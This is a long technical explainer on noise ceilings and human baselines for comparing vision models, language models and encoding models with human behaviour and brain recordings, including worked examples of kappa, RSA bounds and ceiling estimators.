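The wrong answers also differ. Athreya and Malladi recorded how often each model gave the most common human answer, whether or not it was correct. SigLIP did so on 75% of the silhouettes, seven images fewer than it got right, so it must often have been right where the most common human answer was wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the most common human answer on 81%, three images more than it got right, so it sometimes gave that answer when it was wrong.

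### Placing a model among ten people

The ten observers form 45 pairs, whose κ values average 0.489 but range from 0.150 to 0.812. All 45 models fall within that range, even BEiT, an encoder that named only 36% of the silhouettes correctly. Falling within the range is therefore not enough to call a model human-like.

The range is wide partly because each pair's κ is so uncertain. For two people with a true κ of 0.49, 80 images give a 95% interval from about 0.27 to 0.71. Accuracy mismatch widens the range further, since the least and most accurate observers could not have a κ above 0.43 with each other. A model's score is steadier because it averages over ten people, so it should be compared with human scores that are also averages:

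1. Leave out one person and calculate their average κ with the other nine.
2. Calculate the model's average κ with the same nine people.
3. Repeat this for each person.
4. Count how many of the ten people the model beats, which gives its rank.

Athreya and Malladi carried out the first step for every observer, and the ten scores averaged 0.487, ranging from 0.313 to 0.616. They scored the models against all ten people instead of nine at a time, but this should make little difference. If a model's κ with one person is 0.2 below its average, leaving that person out raises the average by only about 0.02.

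| Comparison | Average for people | Range for people | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ between two individuals | 0.489 | 0.150–0.812 | – |
| κ with the rest of the group | 0.487 | 0.313–0.616 | 0.589 |
| Correlation with the group's share of right answers | about 0.66 (estimate) | – | 0.81 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scores above the average person and below the most typical one. The paper doesn't list all ten people's scores, but their average and range mean that between one and six people scored above the model's 0.589. The model therefore ranks between second and seventh out of eleven.

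Even with these averages, a model can easily fall within the human range. Thirty-four of the 45 models, including SigLIP and a ResNet-50, score at least 0.313, the lower limit. One unusual observer sets that limit, and testing more people could only widen the range. A model's rank and its distance from the middle of the distribution are more informative.

### The check on the two conventions

Athreya and Malladi checked whether their scoring method affected the results. The 2020 method calculates κ between a model and each person, then averages the ten values. For all 45 models, that average was within 0.013 of the score against the whole group. They also checked whether comparison with a group average gives models an advantage, since an average is less noisy than an individual. They concluded that it does not, because people scored 0.487 against the other nine and 0.489 in pairs.

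The second result was almost guaranteed because agreement with the group is calculated here as the average of the agreements with each member, so each member's noise still counts. The correlation in the last row of the table is higher for both people and the model because the responses are averaged first, which removes noise. The κ values would probably also have been higher if the researchers had compared everyone with the group's majority answer.

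The check shows that 0.589 and 0.489 can be compared. But 0.489 isn't a noise ceiling, although the paper calls it a ceiling, because a model without people's noise and quirks can exceed it.

### Formal versions of the ranking

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a similar procedure for deciding whether a language model can replace a human annotator. The procedure also leaves out one person at a time, but on each item it compares how well that person and the model agree with the remaining people. Suppose seven of the other nine people call a silhouette a bear and two call it a dog. If the model says "bear" and the person left out says "dog", the model wins that item. A statistical test then determines whether the model did well enough against that person across all items. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of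 the people.

The test gives the model a small advantage because its answers are cheaper. This makes sense when deciding whether to replace annotators, but a test of resemblance should leave it out. The test also doesn't penalize a model for agreeing with the group too well, so a model that always gave the majority answer would pass easily.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to data in which different people answer different items. The test replaces one human answer per item with the model's and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a set margin. The paper also describes a stricter test, the Statistical Turing Test, which requires agreement to stay about the same and so rejects a model that raises it. This better measures whether a model answers like a person, because a real participant would not usually make a group more uniform.

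### A typical person and a varied group

A model can resemble a typical person without reproducing the differences between people. Ten copies of a model that always gives the same answers would have a κ of 1 with each other, whereas the ten human observers averaged 0.489. If a researcher used the copies as participants, either all or none of them would recognise each silhouette, but the human observers disagreed about many of the images.

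To test whether a model's answers vary as people's do, researchers would need several sets of answers from it, perhaps from different prompts or repeated runs. They could calculate κ for every pair of sets and compare the results with the 45 human values. Even a good match would leave some doubt, because randomness in the answers can lower κ between runs that have no consistent differences. The human data has the same limitation, since each person saw each silhouette only once.

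Omar and colleagues make a related distinction between preserving what annotators share and representing their different perspectives. A model can pass their main test while disagreeing with a minority of annotators, so they suggest testing each group separately when those perspectives matter, which would require more than ten observers.

### What the human range means for strategy

Claude Opus 4.6 and several other models fall within the range of these ten people on these silhouettes, as measured by κ. The results are weaker evidence about how the models recognise objects, because one observer might identify a teapot by its spout and another by the arrangement of all its parts, and both could fail on the same difficult images. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) calls sensitivity to the arrangement of parts configural processing.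 To detect it, researchers have to change the arrangement and see whether the answer changes, which the silhouette task doesn't do.

The other three tasks also provide evidence against a general human-like way of seeing. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models closest to people on silhouettes, matched the human choice of the odd one out on 40.4% and 39.2% of the object sets. Always picking the first photograph would have scored about the same, at 39%. Across the four tasks, the rankings of the models correlated at only 0.15 to 0.62.

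On other visual tasks, current models score far below the human range. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 85 problems, such as counting regions or tangled loops. Three people each solved between 94.1% and 97.6% of them. GPT-5.5, whose κ on silhouettes is above the human average, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%.

### Why the gap was larger on distorted images

On the broader model-vs-human benchmark, human–human κ was 0.43, and even OpenCLIP with blurred images stayed below it. Brief viewing alone can't explain the contrast, because people also saw the silhouettes for only 200 milliseconds. But a silhouette's only fine detail is its outline, so a model that receives the full image gains less information that people missed. A silhouette also has no texture inside the object to mislead the model.

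In 2020, the gap between models and people was already smaller on silhouettes than on edge or cue-conflict images. CLIP's results also suggest that the task matters a great deal. Its κ on silhouettes is 93% of the human figure, while the version in the 2021 benchmark averaged a κ of 0.281, about 65% of the human figure there. CLIP is several years older than the commercial models, so a recent model wasn't needed for much of the closeness to people on silhouettes.

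Some of it may come from how the encoders gave their answers. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues took each network's answer from its original ImageNet labels, and ResNet-50 named 54% of the silhouettes correctly. With prototypes made from other silhouettes, a ResNet-50 reached 74% on half of the same images. This brought its accuracy much closer to people's, which raised the limit on its κ.

The remaining increase, from CLIP's 0.453 to Claude Opus 4.6's 0.589, may be due to newer models, but being newer isn't enough, since Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 both scored below CLIP. The silhouettes have also been public for years, so some models may have seen them in training. Learning the correct labels would make a model more accurate, but it wouldn't teach the model to fail on the same silhouettes as people unless it had also learned from the human responses.

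Running the same commercial models on the distorted photographs, with and without blur, would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the models.

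## Noise ceilings for representational similarity

The baselines so far come from people's answers. Researchers can also compare a model with recordings of the brain activity behind those answers, often using representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA tests whether two images that produce similar activity in a person's brain also produce similar activity in the model. Its noise ceiling has an upper and a lower bound, and both depend on how many people took part and how noisy their recordings were.

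### A four-image example

Suppose three people look at pictures of a cat, a dog, a chair and a car while a scanner records responses in two patches of their visual cortex. Real studies record many more patches, but the steps are the same. Person A's two responses are (5, 1) to the cat, (5, 2) to the dog, (1, 1) to the chair and (1, 4) to the car. The distance between the cat and the car is √((5 − 1)² + (1 − 4)²) = 5. The distances for all six pairs of images make up Person A's representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). The table lists invented RDMs for all three people, their average, and an RDM computed the same way from a model's internal activations.

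| Pair | Person A | Person B | Person C | Average | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat–dog | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Cat–chair | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Cat–car | 5.0 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Dog–chair | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| Dog–car | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Chair–car | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

The model's distances are on a different scale from the people's, so researchers often compare only the order of the pairs. They rank the pairs in each column from most alike to most different and correlate the ranks, which gives Spearman's correlation. Person A's ranks, from the top of the table down, are 1, 3, 6, 4, 5, 2 and the model's are 5, 2, 3, 4, 6, 1. These correlate at 0.20. The model correlates at 0.43 with Person B and 0.26 with Person C, so its score is the average of the three, 0.30. The score is low mainly because the model represents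 the cat and the dog very differently, while all three people's brains responded to them similarly.

In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) recommend comparing distances by rank because a scanner may distort their sizes. For models that predict many ties, such as one that only separates animals from objects, they prefer Kendall's τ-a to Spearman's rank correlation, because Spearman's can favour such a simplified model over the true one.

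### The upper and lower bounds

Even a perfect model of what the three brains share could not correlate at 1 with each of them. Nili and colleagues' toolbox therefore included a noise ceiling, which uses the average of people's RDMs as a substitute for the perfect model:

1. For the upper bound, average everyone's RDMs, correlate each person's RDM with that average, and take the mean of the correlations.
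2. For the lower bound, correlate each person's RDM with the average of the other people's RDMs, and again take the mean.

| Compared with each person | Person A | Person B | Person C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all three (upper bound) | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Average of the other two (lower bound) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Model | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The model reaches 48% of the lower bound. As the cat and dog show, it misses structure that the three people share.

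Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Advanced topics talk*, explains why no RDM can exceed the upper bound. If researchers convert each individual's RDM to ranks and then average them, no other RDM has a higher average Spearman correlation with the individual RDMs. An average of raw distances, as in the example, can fall slightly short of this limit. Finding the limit for τ-a requires an iterative search.

Schütt and colleagues describe both bounds as scores for a model that can produce any RDM. For the upper bound, researchers fit this model to the same people they test it on, so it also fits their noise and scores higher than the true model would. For the lower bound, they fit it to everyone except one person and test it on that person. This removes the overfitting, but the fitted RDM is still noisy because it is based on a limited number of people, so it scores lower than the true model would. The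 true model's score should therefore fall between the bounds on average. Nili and colleagues found this in a simulation with 12 artificial subjects and 92 images, where they knew the true RDM.

Both bounds treat individual differences as noise, so a model fitted to each person could exceed them.

### What pure noise does to the upper bound

Suppose the recordings contain no information about the images, so that people's RDMs are unrelated. Give each RDM a variance of 1. The average of n unrelated RDMs has a variance of 1/n and a standard deviation of 1/√n. One person's RDM makes up 1/n of the average and is unrelated to the rest of it, so its covariance with the average is 1/n. The correlation is then:

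(1/n) / (1 × 1/√n) = 1/√n

The upper bound is therefore about 0.5 for four people and 0.2 for twenty-five, even though there is nothing for a model to explain. The lower bound is about 0, because each person is compared with an average that excludes them.

The same reasoning applies when people's RDMs share some structure. If any two people's RDMs correlate at r, the upper bound is √(r + (1 − r)/n), the lower bound is r / √(r + (1 − r)/(n − 1)), and a perfect model of the shared structure scores √r. The table gives these values for r = 0.05, which is low but realistic for brain recordings.

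| People | Upper bound, pure noise | Upper bound, r = 0.05 | Lower bound, r = 0.05 | Perfect shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 61 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

With four people, the upper bound is almost the same whether the data are pure noise or contain real shared structure, so a high upper bound doesn't show that the data are good. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* describes the upper bound as a slight overestimate, which is accurate only when the recordings are reliable or the group is large.

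### What it means to reach the ceiling

Nili and colleagues interpret a score between the bounds as meaning that a model performs as well as any model can, given the noise. This holds in their simulation, where the model between the bounds was the true one, but it can fail when the bounds are far apart. A model that correlates at 0.10 with each person is above the lower bound of 0.08 in the row for four people, although a perfect shared model would score more than twice as high. Adding people raises the lower bound but leaves the model's score unchanged, so the model reaches only 60% of the bound with 25 people and about half with 61.

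A low ceiling can therefore make a mediocre model look complete. Schütt and colleagues conclude only that researchers cannot statistically reject a model that is not significantly below the ceiling, and would need more data to reveal its remaining faults. Several models that disagree with one another can all pass this test, even though at most one of them can be exactly right.

*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared 37 models with the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a region involved in recognising objects, in people and monkeys. One of the models was AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. Its layers became steadily more similar to human IT from the first to the last, according to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's summary, *Deep convolutional neural net model explains IT object representational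 space*. AlexNet reached the noise ceiling after the researchers remixed its final stages, which means they combined existing features with new weights to emphasise the same categories of meaning that IT does.

The result is evidence that AlexNet had learned features that could be remixed into an IT-like RDM. It is weaker evidence that AlexNet itself arranged images as IT does, because its features had to be remixed first. Group size also matters, because a ceiling based on very few people is easy to reach if the recordings are noisy. Nili and colleagues had only four people when they demonstrated their toolbox on real recordings of human IT.

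Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, used more people and a stricter test. They compared nine networks, with 8 to 201 layers, to existing brain scans of 24 volunteers who had viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places. They reweighted each network's features using some of the images and people, then tested the resulting RDM on other images and people, so fitting noise could not improve a network's score.

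Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained copies, and adjusting the weights improved the match by a further 124%. These are relative gains, not shares of the ceiling. But if no network can score above 100%, one that improves by 124% must have started at 45% or below. Training on object recognition alone therefore left the networks, on average, well short of the ceiling.

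Storrs and colleagues explain the need for weights with two imaginary networks that both detect edges. One has equal numbers of detectors for every orientation, while most of the other's units detect a single orientation. The two networks contain the same features but produce different RDMs, so a low score can mean that a network has the right features in the wrong proportions.

After training and weighting, all nine networks matched IT about equally well despite their different designs, so a high score in this comparison could not show that IT uses any particular design.

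### Street scenes and 61 brains

Tan and Deng (2026), in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, reanalysed public recordings from a much larger group of 63 adults. These people viewed street-level photographs of Berlin while 64 scalp electrodes measured their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Each person saw 56 scenes nine times and rated them on a different scale each time, such as safety or beauty. One image was missing from the public data and two people had too few usable trials, which left 61 people and 55 scenes, or 1,485 pairs of scenes.

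Noise makes ordinary distances too large, because two noisy recordings differ even when the brain responds identically. Tan and Deng therefore divided each scene's trials into three parts. They multiplied the difference between two scenes in one part by the difference between the same two scenes in another part. Noise in separate parts is unrelated, so it cancels out on average, and two scenes that evoke the same response have an expected distance of zero.

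Tan and Deng checked the ceiling directly on data from before each image appeared, when nobody's brain activity could yet reflect it. The formula predicts an upper bound of 1/√61 = 0.128 and a lower bound of 0 for this period, and they measured 0.128 and 0.000. Because the upper bound was above zero even without a response to the image, they compared models with the lower bound, which was 0.193 from 150 to 500 milliseconds after the signal that marked the image.

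Tan and Deng tested 17 sets of features. Thirteen came from pretrained vision models, and the others included a standard description of the edges in an image and the participants' own ratings. For each model, they used the layer that best matched the average brain RDM. The last column of the table gives the correlation between people's average ratings and the ratings predicted from the model layer that predicts them best.

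| Features | Correlation with people's RDMs | Share of the lower bound | Prediction of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.098 | 51% | 0.81 |
| SegFormer | 0.085 | 44% | 0.75 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.073 | 38% | 0.80 |
| Edge description | 0.070 | 36% | 0.51 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 0.059 | 30% | 0.80 |
| SigLIP SO400M | 0.040 | 21% | 0.87 |
| People's own ratings | 0.026 | 14% | – |

The best model, a version of DINOv2, learned from images without labels. A larger version did worse. The edge description, which involves no training, scored about as well as most of the pretrained models but captured different structure, so adding its RDM to DINOv2's raised the combined score to 57% of the lower bound.

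SigLIP SO400M predicted people's ratings best, but it matched the brain recordings less well than any other features computed from the images. The ratings matched the recordings even less. People's judgements of a street were organised differently from their brains' first responses to it, so a model can predict one without resembling the other.

The gap between the models and the ceiling is more certain than the ranking of the models. Tan and Deng repeated the analysis with other time windows, distance measures and sets of electrodes, and the best features always reached between 15% and 51% of the ceiling's lower bound. But the best model changed with the distance measure. DINOv2 ViT-B also beat CLIP ViT-B/32 reliably when they tested whether the result would hold for new people (p = 0.008), but not for new streets (p = 0.13).

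The second kind of test matters because a study samples images as well as people. Schütt and colleagues simulated pairs of models that were equally good over a large pool of images, then compared each pair on a small sample from that pool. With 40 subjects, tests that accounted only for differences between people wrongly showed one model to be better in up to 60% of cases, instead of the intended 5%. Recording more people made the problem worse because it measured the peculiarities of the chosen images more precisely.

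A ceiling can also include shared structure that has nothing to do with the images. The experimenters had shown half of the scenes in one block of trials and half in another, with the same division for everyone, so any change in the recordings between blocks would make people's RDMs more alike. Before Tan and Deng corrected for this, the lower bound was 0.281. An RDM that recorded only which block each scene belonged to reached 78% of that bound, which would have made it the best-scoring model of urban perception. With the correction, the lower bound fell to 0.193 and the block RDM's score fell to about zero.

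### Why 51% of the ceiling is 21% of the variance

The 51% figure is the ratio of two correlations with individuals, 0.098 / 0.193. Tan and Deng also correlated DINOv2's RDM with the average RDM of all 61 people, a method that does not involve the ceiling, and got 0.390. This is much higher than 0.098 because averaging removes most of the noise in individual recordings.

Some noise remains in the average. Tan and Deng estimated its reliability at 0.578 from two halves of the data, which the Spearman–Brown formula raises to 0.732 for the full group. The correlation between a perfect shared model and the average would be the square root of the reliability. Dividing by it estimates how well DINOv2 would correlate with an average free of noise:

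0.390 / √0.732 = 0.456

The 46% is lower than the 51% because the two methods divide by different numbers. The lower bound compares each person with an average of 60 others that still contains noise, so it is lower than the score of a perfect shared model, and dividing by it makes a model look slightly better. By the formulas above, a lower bound of 0.193 with 61 people implies that a perfect shared model would score about 0.22. DINOv2's score of 0.098 is 44% of that, which is close to the 46%.

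The step from 46% to 21% comes instead from squaring the correlation, which gives the share of variance explained (0.456² = 0.21). Here, DINOv2's RDM accounts for 21% of the reliable variation in the order of the scene pairs. Taking "half of the noise ceiling" to mean that the model explains half of what people share would overestimate that share by more than a factor of two.

Both methods count stable individual differences as noise. Both also rely on scalp electrodes, which mainly detect activity near the surface of the brain, so the gap might be different in deeper regions.

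### Brain responses and similarity judgements from the same people

In the street-scene study, only the EEG comparison had a noise ceiling. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) computed ceilings for both brain activity and behaviour, using data from the same eight people. The eight viewed 906 photographs of everyday scenes during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow. They separately arranged 100 of the photographs on a screen, placing similar images close together.

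Bavaresco and colleagues compared vision models with language models that never received the images. They used one human-written caption per photograph, had five captioning models write others, and converted the captions into vectors with language models trained only on text. An RDM built from these vectors contains a measure of how different the captions are for each pair of images.

In brain regions that respond strongly to faces, bodies or places, the best captions matched people's RDMs about as well as the vision models did. Both kinds of model remained far below the noise ceiling, especially in the regions for places. Bavaresco and colleagues conclude that the models account for less than half of the explainable variance. If they based this on the ratio of correlations, it understates the shortfall, because a correlation at half the ceiling corresponds to only a quarter of the explainable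 variance.

On the similarity judgements, some captions matched people better than every vision model, and the best captions approached the lower bound of the ceiling. A description of an image seems to contain much of the information people use to arrange pictures by similarity, but the brain regions also respond to differences that neither the captions nor the vision models capture. The judgements covered only 100 of the 906 images, so the two tests are not identical, but each result has a ceiling computed from its own data.

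A model close to the lower bound has more room for improvement with eight people than with 61. For example, if two people's similarity judgements correlated at 0.20, a perfect shared model would score 0.45, while the lower bound with eight people would be 0.36. A model at that bound would have reached 80% of the attainable correlation and 64% of the shared variance. The same problem affects comparisons between brain regions. Dividing by the ceiling does not fully remove differences in noise between regions, because with so few people noise also changes how far each bound is from the true value.

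Bavaresco and colleagues also chose each model's best layer separately for each person, and the language models had dozens of layers. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and choosing a layer for each person can fit some of what is specific to that person. The average of the other seven people, which sets the lower bound, has no such advantage. Choosing the layer on some images and scoring it on others would make the comparison fairer. Tan and Deng ran a partial check of this kind by choosing each layer on 60 people and testing it on the remaining one. The choice never changed, but they chose and scored the layers on the same 55 scenes.

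## Noise ceilings for models that predict brain responses

Encoding models predict the recorded signal itself, and researchers usually fit them separately to each person, whereas a representational dissimilarity matrix gives one prediction for everyone. A fitted model can capture stable features of one brain that other brains lack, which makes the noise ceiling harder to estimate. Maier and colleagues found that five common estimators tend to set the ceiling too low when the repeated recordings come from different people. The literature survey in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* suggests that many papers also misread the ceiling, mistaking the largest share of variance a model could explain for the highest correlation it could reach.

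### Fitting a model to one person's recordings

Researchers start with a recording of someone's brain activity during a film, a story or a series of images, and a network that can process the same material. The usual procedure is:

1. Run the material through the network and save its internal activations for each image or moment.
2. Set aside part of the recording for testing.
3. On the rest, give each activation a weight, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the signal at one recording site. A site is an electrode in EEG or a voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, in fMRI.
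4. Use the same weights to predict the signal in the test part, and correlate the prediction with the recording.
5. Repeat this for every site, divide each correlation by the site's noise ceiling and average the results.

A network can have thousands of activations, enough for the weights to fit the noise in the training data. Testing on new data stops this from raising the score, but only if the test data are independent of the training data. The fMRI signal changes slowly, so a test time point picked at random closely resembles the training time points just before and after it. Maier and colleagues recommend testing on blocks of consecutive time points, with unused gaps between them and the training data.

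d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *TRIBE*, describe a more elaborate encoding model, which won a 2025 competition to predict people's brain responses to films. It combines activations from a language model, an audio model and a video model. A further network, trained on four people at once, turns these into predictions for 1,000 areas of the brain, with a final layer specific to each person. The average correlation on held-out recordings was 0.31, compared with 0.29 when the researchers trained a separate model for each person. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) introduces a successor that learned from 25 people.

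Raw correlations like these are hard to compare. TRIBE scored 0.32 on a new season of *Friends* but 0.17 on a silent Charlie Chaplin film. The model may have predicted responses to the silent film less well, as d'Ascoli and colleagues assume, but the film may also have evoked weaker or less consistent responses. Scores for different participants are also hard to compare. Across the unfamiliar films, TRIBE averaged between 0.21 and 0.24 for three of the four participants and 0.17 for the other, whose recordings may have been noisier. A separate ceiling for each film and person would help distinguish these explanations.

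### The ceiling for averaged repeats

When a person sees the same images several times, researchers often average the responses to each image before they score a model. Suppose the part of a voxel's response that repeats every time (the signal) has a variance of 0.2 across images, and the noise has a variance of 0.8. Averaging n repeats leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise variance by n, so the average has a variance of 0.2 + 0.8/n.

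As in the first section, the highest possible correlation is the square root of the signal's share of the total variance:

ceiling = √(signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / n))

| Repeats in the average | Highest possible correlation | Largest share of variance a model could explain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 71% |
| 40 | 0.95 | 91% |

The last column is the square of the one before it. It also equals the correlation between two separate averages of that many repeats, because both averages contain noise. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) explains that the ceiling uses the square root because the recording contains noise but a perfect prediction does not.

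The ceiling has to match the data used to score the model. A model that correlates at 0.40 with single responses at this voxel has reached 89% of the ceiling for single responses. The same model would correlate at 0.76 with the average of ten repeats, which is also 89% of the ceiling for that average. Dividing 0.76 by the ceiling for single responses would give 169%.

Published ceilings also come in different units. *AVID* (2026), a set of brain scans of people forming mental images in response to sound, gives its ceilings as percentages of variance for the average of two repeats. The ceiling in the superior temporal gyrus, a region involved in hearing, was 13.9% for the most vivid images in one part of the dataset. That corresponds to a maximum correlation of about 0.37, so a model with a correlation of 0.14 there would be far below the ceiling.

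### Five ways to estimate the ceiling

Researchers can't observe the signal and noise variances directly, so they estimate the ceiling from how well repeated recordings agree. Split-half reliability and across-trial variance give a ceiling for averaged responses, while leave-one-out correlation, trial-to-mean correlation and leave-one-out prediction give a ceiling for single recordings. The figures below assume ten repeats at the example voxel, where the true ceilings are 0.85 for the average and 0.45 for a single recording.

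To calculate split-half reliability, researchers divide the repeats into two groups of five, average each group and correlate the averages. The correlation here would be 0.56. Each half has twice as much noise variance as the full average, so they apply the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), which gives 0.71. The correct ceiling is the square root of this, 0.85. Because the result depends on how the repeats are divided, researchers repeat the calculation for many random splits.

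The noise ceiling can also be estimated from the variance across trials, without splitting the repeats. The averaged responses vary across images with a variance of 0.28. Responses to the same image vary across repeats with a variance of 0.8, so averaging 10 repeats leaves a noise variance of 0.8 / 10 = 0.08. Subtracting this from 0.28 leaves a signal variance of 0.20, and the ceiling is again √(0.20 / 0.28) ≈ 0.85.

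With few repeats, this method substantially overestimates the ceiling if the variance across n repeats is calculated by dividing by n instead of n − 1. With two repeats, dividing by n halves the estimated noise variance and raises the ceiling at the example voxel from 0.58 to 0.82.

Leave-one-out correlation compares each recording with the average of the other nine. It gives 0.37, which is below the true 0.45 because the average still contains some noise. Trial-to-mean correlation compares each recording with the average of all ten, including itself, and gives 0.53. These are the same calculations as the lower and upper bounds for RDMs, applied to the signal at one site.

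Leave-one-out prediction, which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2021, estimates a noise ceiling by using other recordings in place of the model. Researchers fit weights that predict one recording from all the sites in the others, then test the prediction on held-out data. They repeat this with increasingly large pools of recordings and fit the curve c × (1 − e^(−n/τ)) to the results, where n is the pool size and τ sets how fast the curve flattens. The ceiling is c, the level the curve approaches.

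| Estimator | Formula | Repeats from one person under identical conditions | Recordings from different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half reliability | √(2r / (1 + r)), where r is the correlation between the two halves | Accurate if all repeats are equally noisy | Too low, but improves with more people |
| Across-trial variance | √((V − E/n) / V), where V is the variance of the average and E the noise variance | Accurate | Too low, but improves with more people |
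| Leave-one-out correlation | Correlation of one recording with the average of the others | Too low, but improves with more repeats | Too low even with unlimited people |
| Trial-to-mean correlation | Correlation of one recording with the average of all | Usually too high, but improves with more repeats | Too low once there are enough people |
| Leave-one-out prediction | Correlation of one recording with its prediction from the others | Too low unless there is a great deal of data | Too low unless there is a great deal of data |

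The table follows Maier and colleagues' formulas, which assume long recordings. The estimators also assume that the noise in different recordings is unrelated. If a slow drift in the scanner affects several repeats similarly, all five estimators count it as signal and set the ceiling too high. By contrast, Maier and colleagues count a change in heart rate at a frightening moment in a film as signal, because it happens on every viewing and a model of the film could in principle predict it.

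### When the recordings come from different people

Many experiments play a film or story to each person only once, so the only repeats are other people's recordings. Maier and colleagues describe the response at each site as a weighted mixture of underlying signals. One signal might follow the brightness of the picture and another the presence of speech. The weights stay the same across one person's repeats under identical conditions, which the paper calls the homogeneous regime, but differ between people, which it calls the heterogeneous regime.

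In the worked example in the first section, 0.5 of the variance was shared between people, 0.2 came from individual differences and 0.3 was noise. An encoding model fitted to one person can learn both the shared and the individual part, so its ceiling is √0.7, or 0.84. Other people's recordings contain only the shared part, so any estimator that compares people site by site wrongly counts individual differences as noise. The table gives the values that Maier and colleagues' formulas imply for this example.

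| | 4 people | 16 people | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicting one person** | | | |
| True ceiling | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Leave-one-out correlation | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Trial-to-mean correlation | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| **Predicting the group average** | | | |
| True ceiling | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Split-half reliability or across-trial variance | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

For a model that predicts the group average, the error is small and disappears as people are added, because averaging also removes most individual differences from the data. For a model that predicts individuals, adding people does not remove the error, because both correlations approach 0.71, the ceiling for the shared part alone. With four people, the trial-to-mean correlation is already below the true ceiling, so researchers are wrong to report it as an upper bound.

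Leave-one-out prediction can avoid this error when people have the same signals in different places. In a noise-free example with two recording sites per person, site 1 follows brightness and site 2 follows speech in half of the people, and the sites are swapped in the other half. If the two signals are unrelated, site 1 in one person correlates at only 0.71 with the average of site 1 in everyone else. Leave-one-out prediction can use both sites in the other people, so it can recover the right signal and reach the correct ceiling of 1.

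It needs a lot of data to do so. In one of the datasets that Maier and colleagues used, 16 people watched an episode of the television series *Sherlock*. Even with only the 296 voxels from the first visual area (V1), the other 15 people provide 4,440 predictors for each voxel, more than twice the 1,976 time points in the recording. With so many weights to fit, the predictions become worse on new data. The exponential curve lowers the estimate further because it levels off quickly and doesn't account for the way added predictors can make predictions worse.

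Ten of the 23 papers in Maier and colleagues' list of published methods use leave-one-out prediction, and all ten are about language. Maier and colleagues suggest that this method's low estimates of the ceiling may explain why models so often score above it in language research.

The survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023) describes noise ceilings as separating variance due to the stimulus from variance "due to noise or individual differences". A ceiling defined this way suits a model that makes one prediction for everyone, but it is too low for a model with weights fitted to each person. Maier and colleagues note that comparisons of RDMs do not have this bias.

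One person's responses to the same stimulus can also differ for reasons other than noise. EEG electrodes may sit in slightly different positions from one day to the next, and an image that is new the first time is familiar the second. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* states the usual assumption that responses do not change systematically over repetitions. When they do, the estimators count the change as noise.

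### Tests on simulated and real recordings

Maier and colleagues checked their formulas on simulated recordings, for which they knew the true ceiling. Each simulated brain had 100 voxels in a square grid. Each underlying signal was centred somewhere on the grid and weakened with distance from that point. To imitate different people, the researchers shifted each centre randomly by up to five voxels in each direction. They then compared the results with three sets of real recordings.

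| Dataset | Recordings | Sites | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS fMRI | 12 repeats from one person | 1,049 voxels in V1 | 100 images |
| THINGS EEG | 80 repeats from one person | 1,700 combinations of electrode and time | 200 images |
| Sherlock fMRI | 16 people, one viewing each | 296 voxels in V1 and 327 in the inferior temporal cortex | 48 minutes of film |

When the simulated responses were repeats from one person, split-half reliability and across-trial variance matched the true ceiling once there were enough repeats. Leave-one-out correlation approached the ceiling from below, and trial-to-mean correlation approached it from above. When the simulated responses came from different people, all these estimators underestimated the true ceiling. Trial-to-mean correlation dropped below it at about eight people, and leave-one-out prediction levelled off far below it.

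With few repeats and weak signals, the split-half reliability and across-trial variance methods gave ceilings that were too high instead. Both involve an estimate of the signal variance that can be negative by chance, and researchers replace negative values with zero before taking the square root. Suppose a voxel has no signal, and its estimated share of signal is 0.04 in half of all experiments and −0.04 in the other half. The estimated ceiling would be 0.20 in the first half and zero in the second, so it would average 0.10 even though the true ceiling is zero. The blog post *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* also warns about split-half correlations near zero. The author's laboratory typically had hundreds of images and about 50 repeats of each, far more than most fMRI studies collect.

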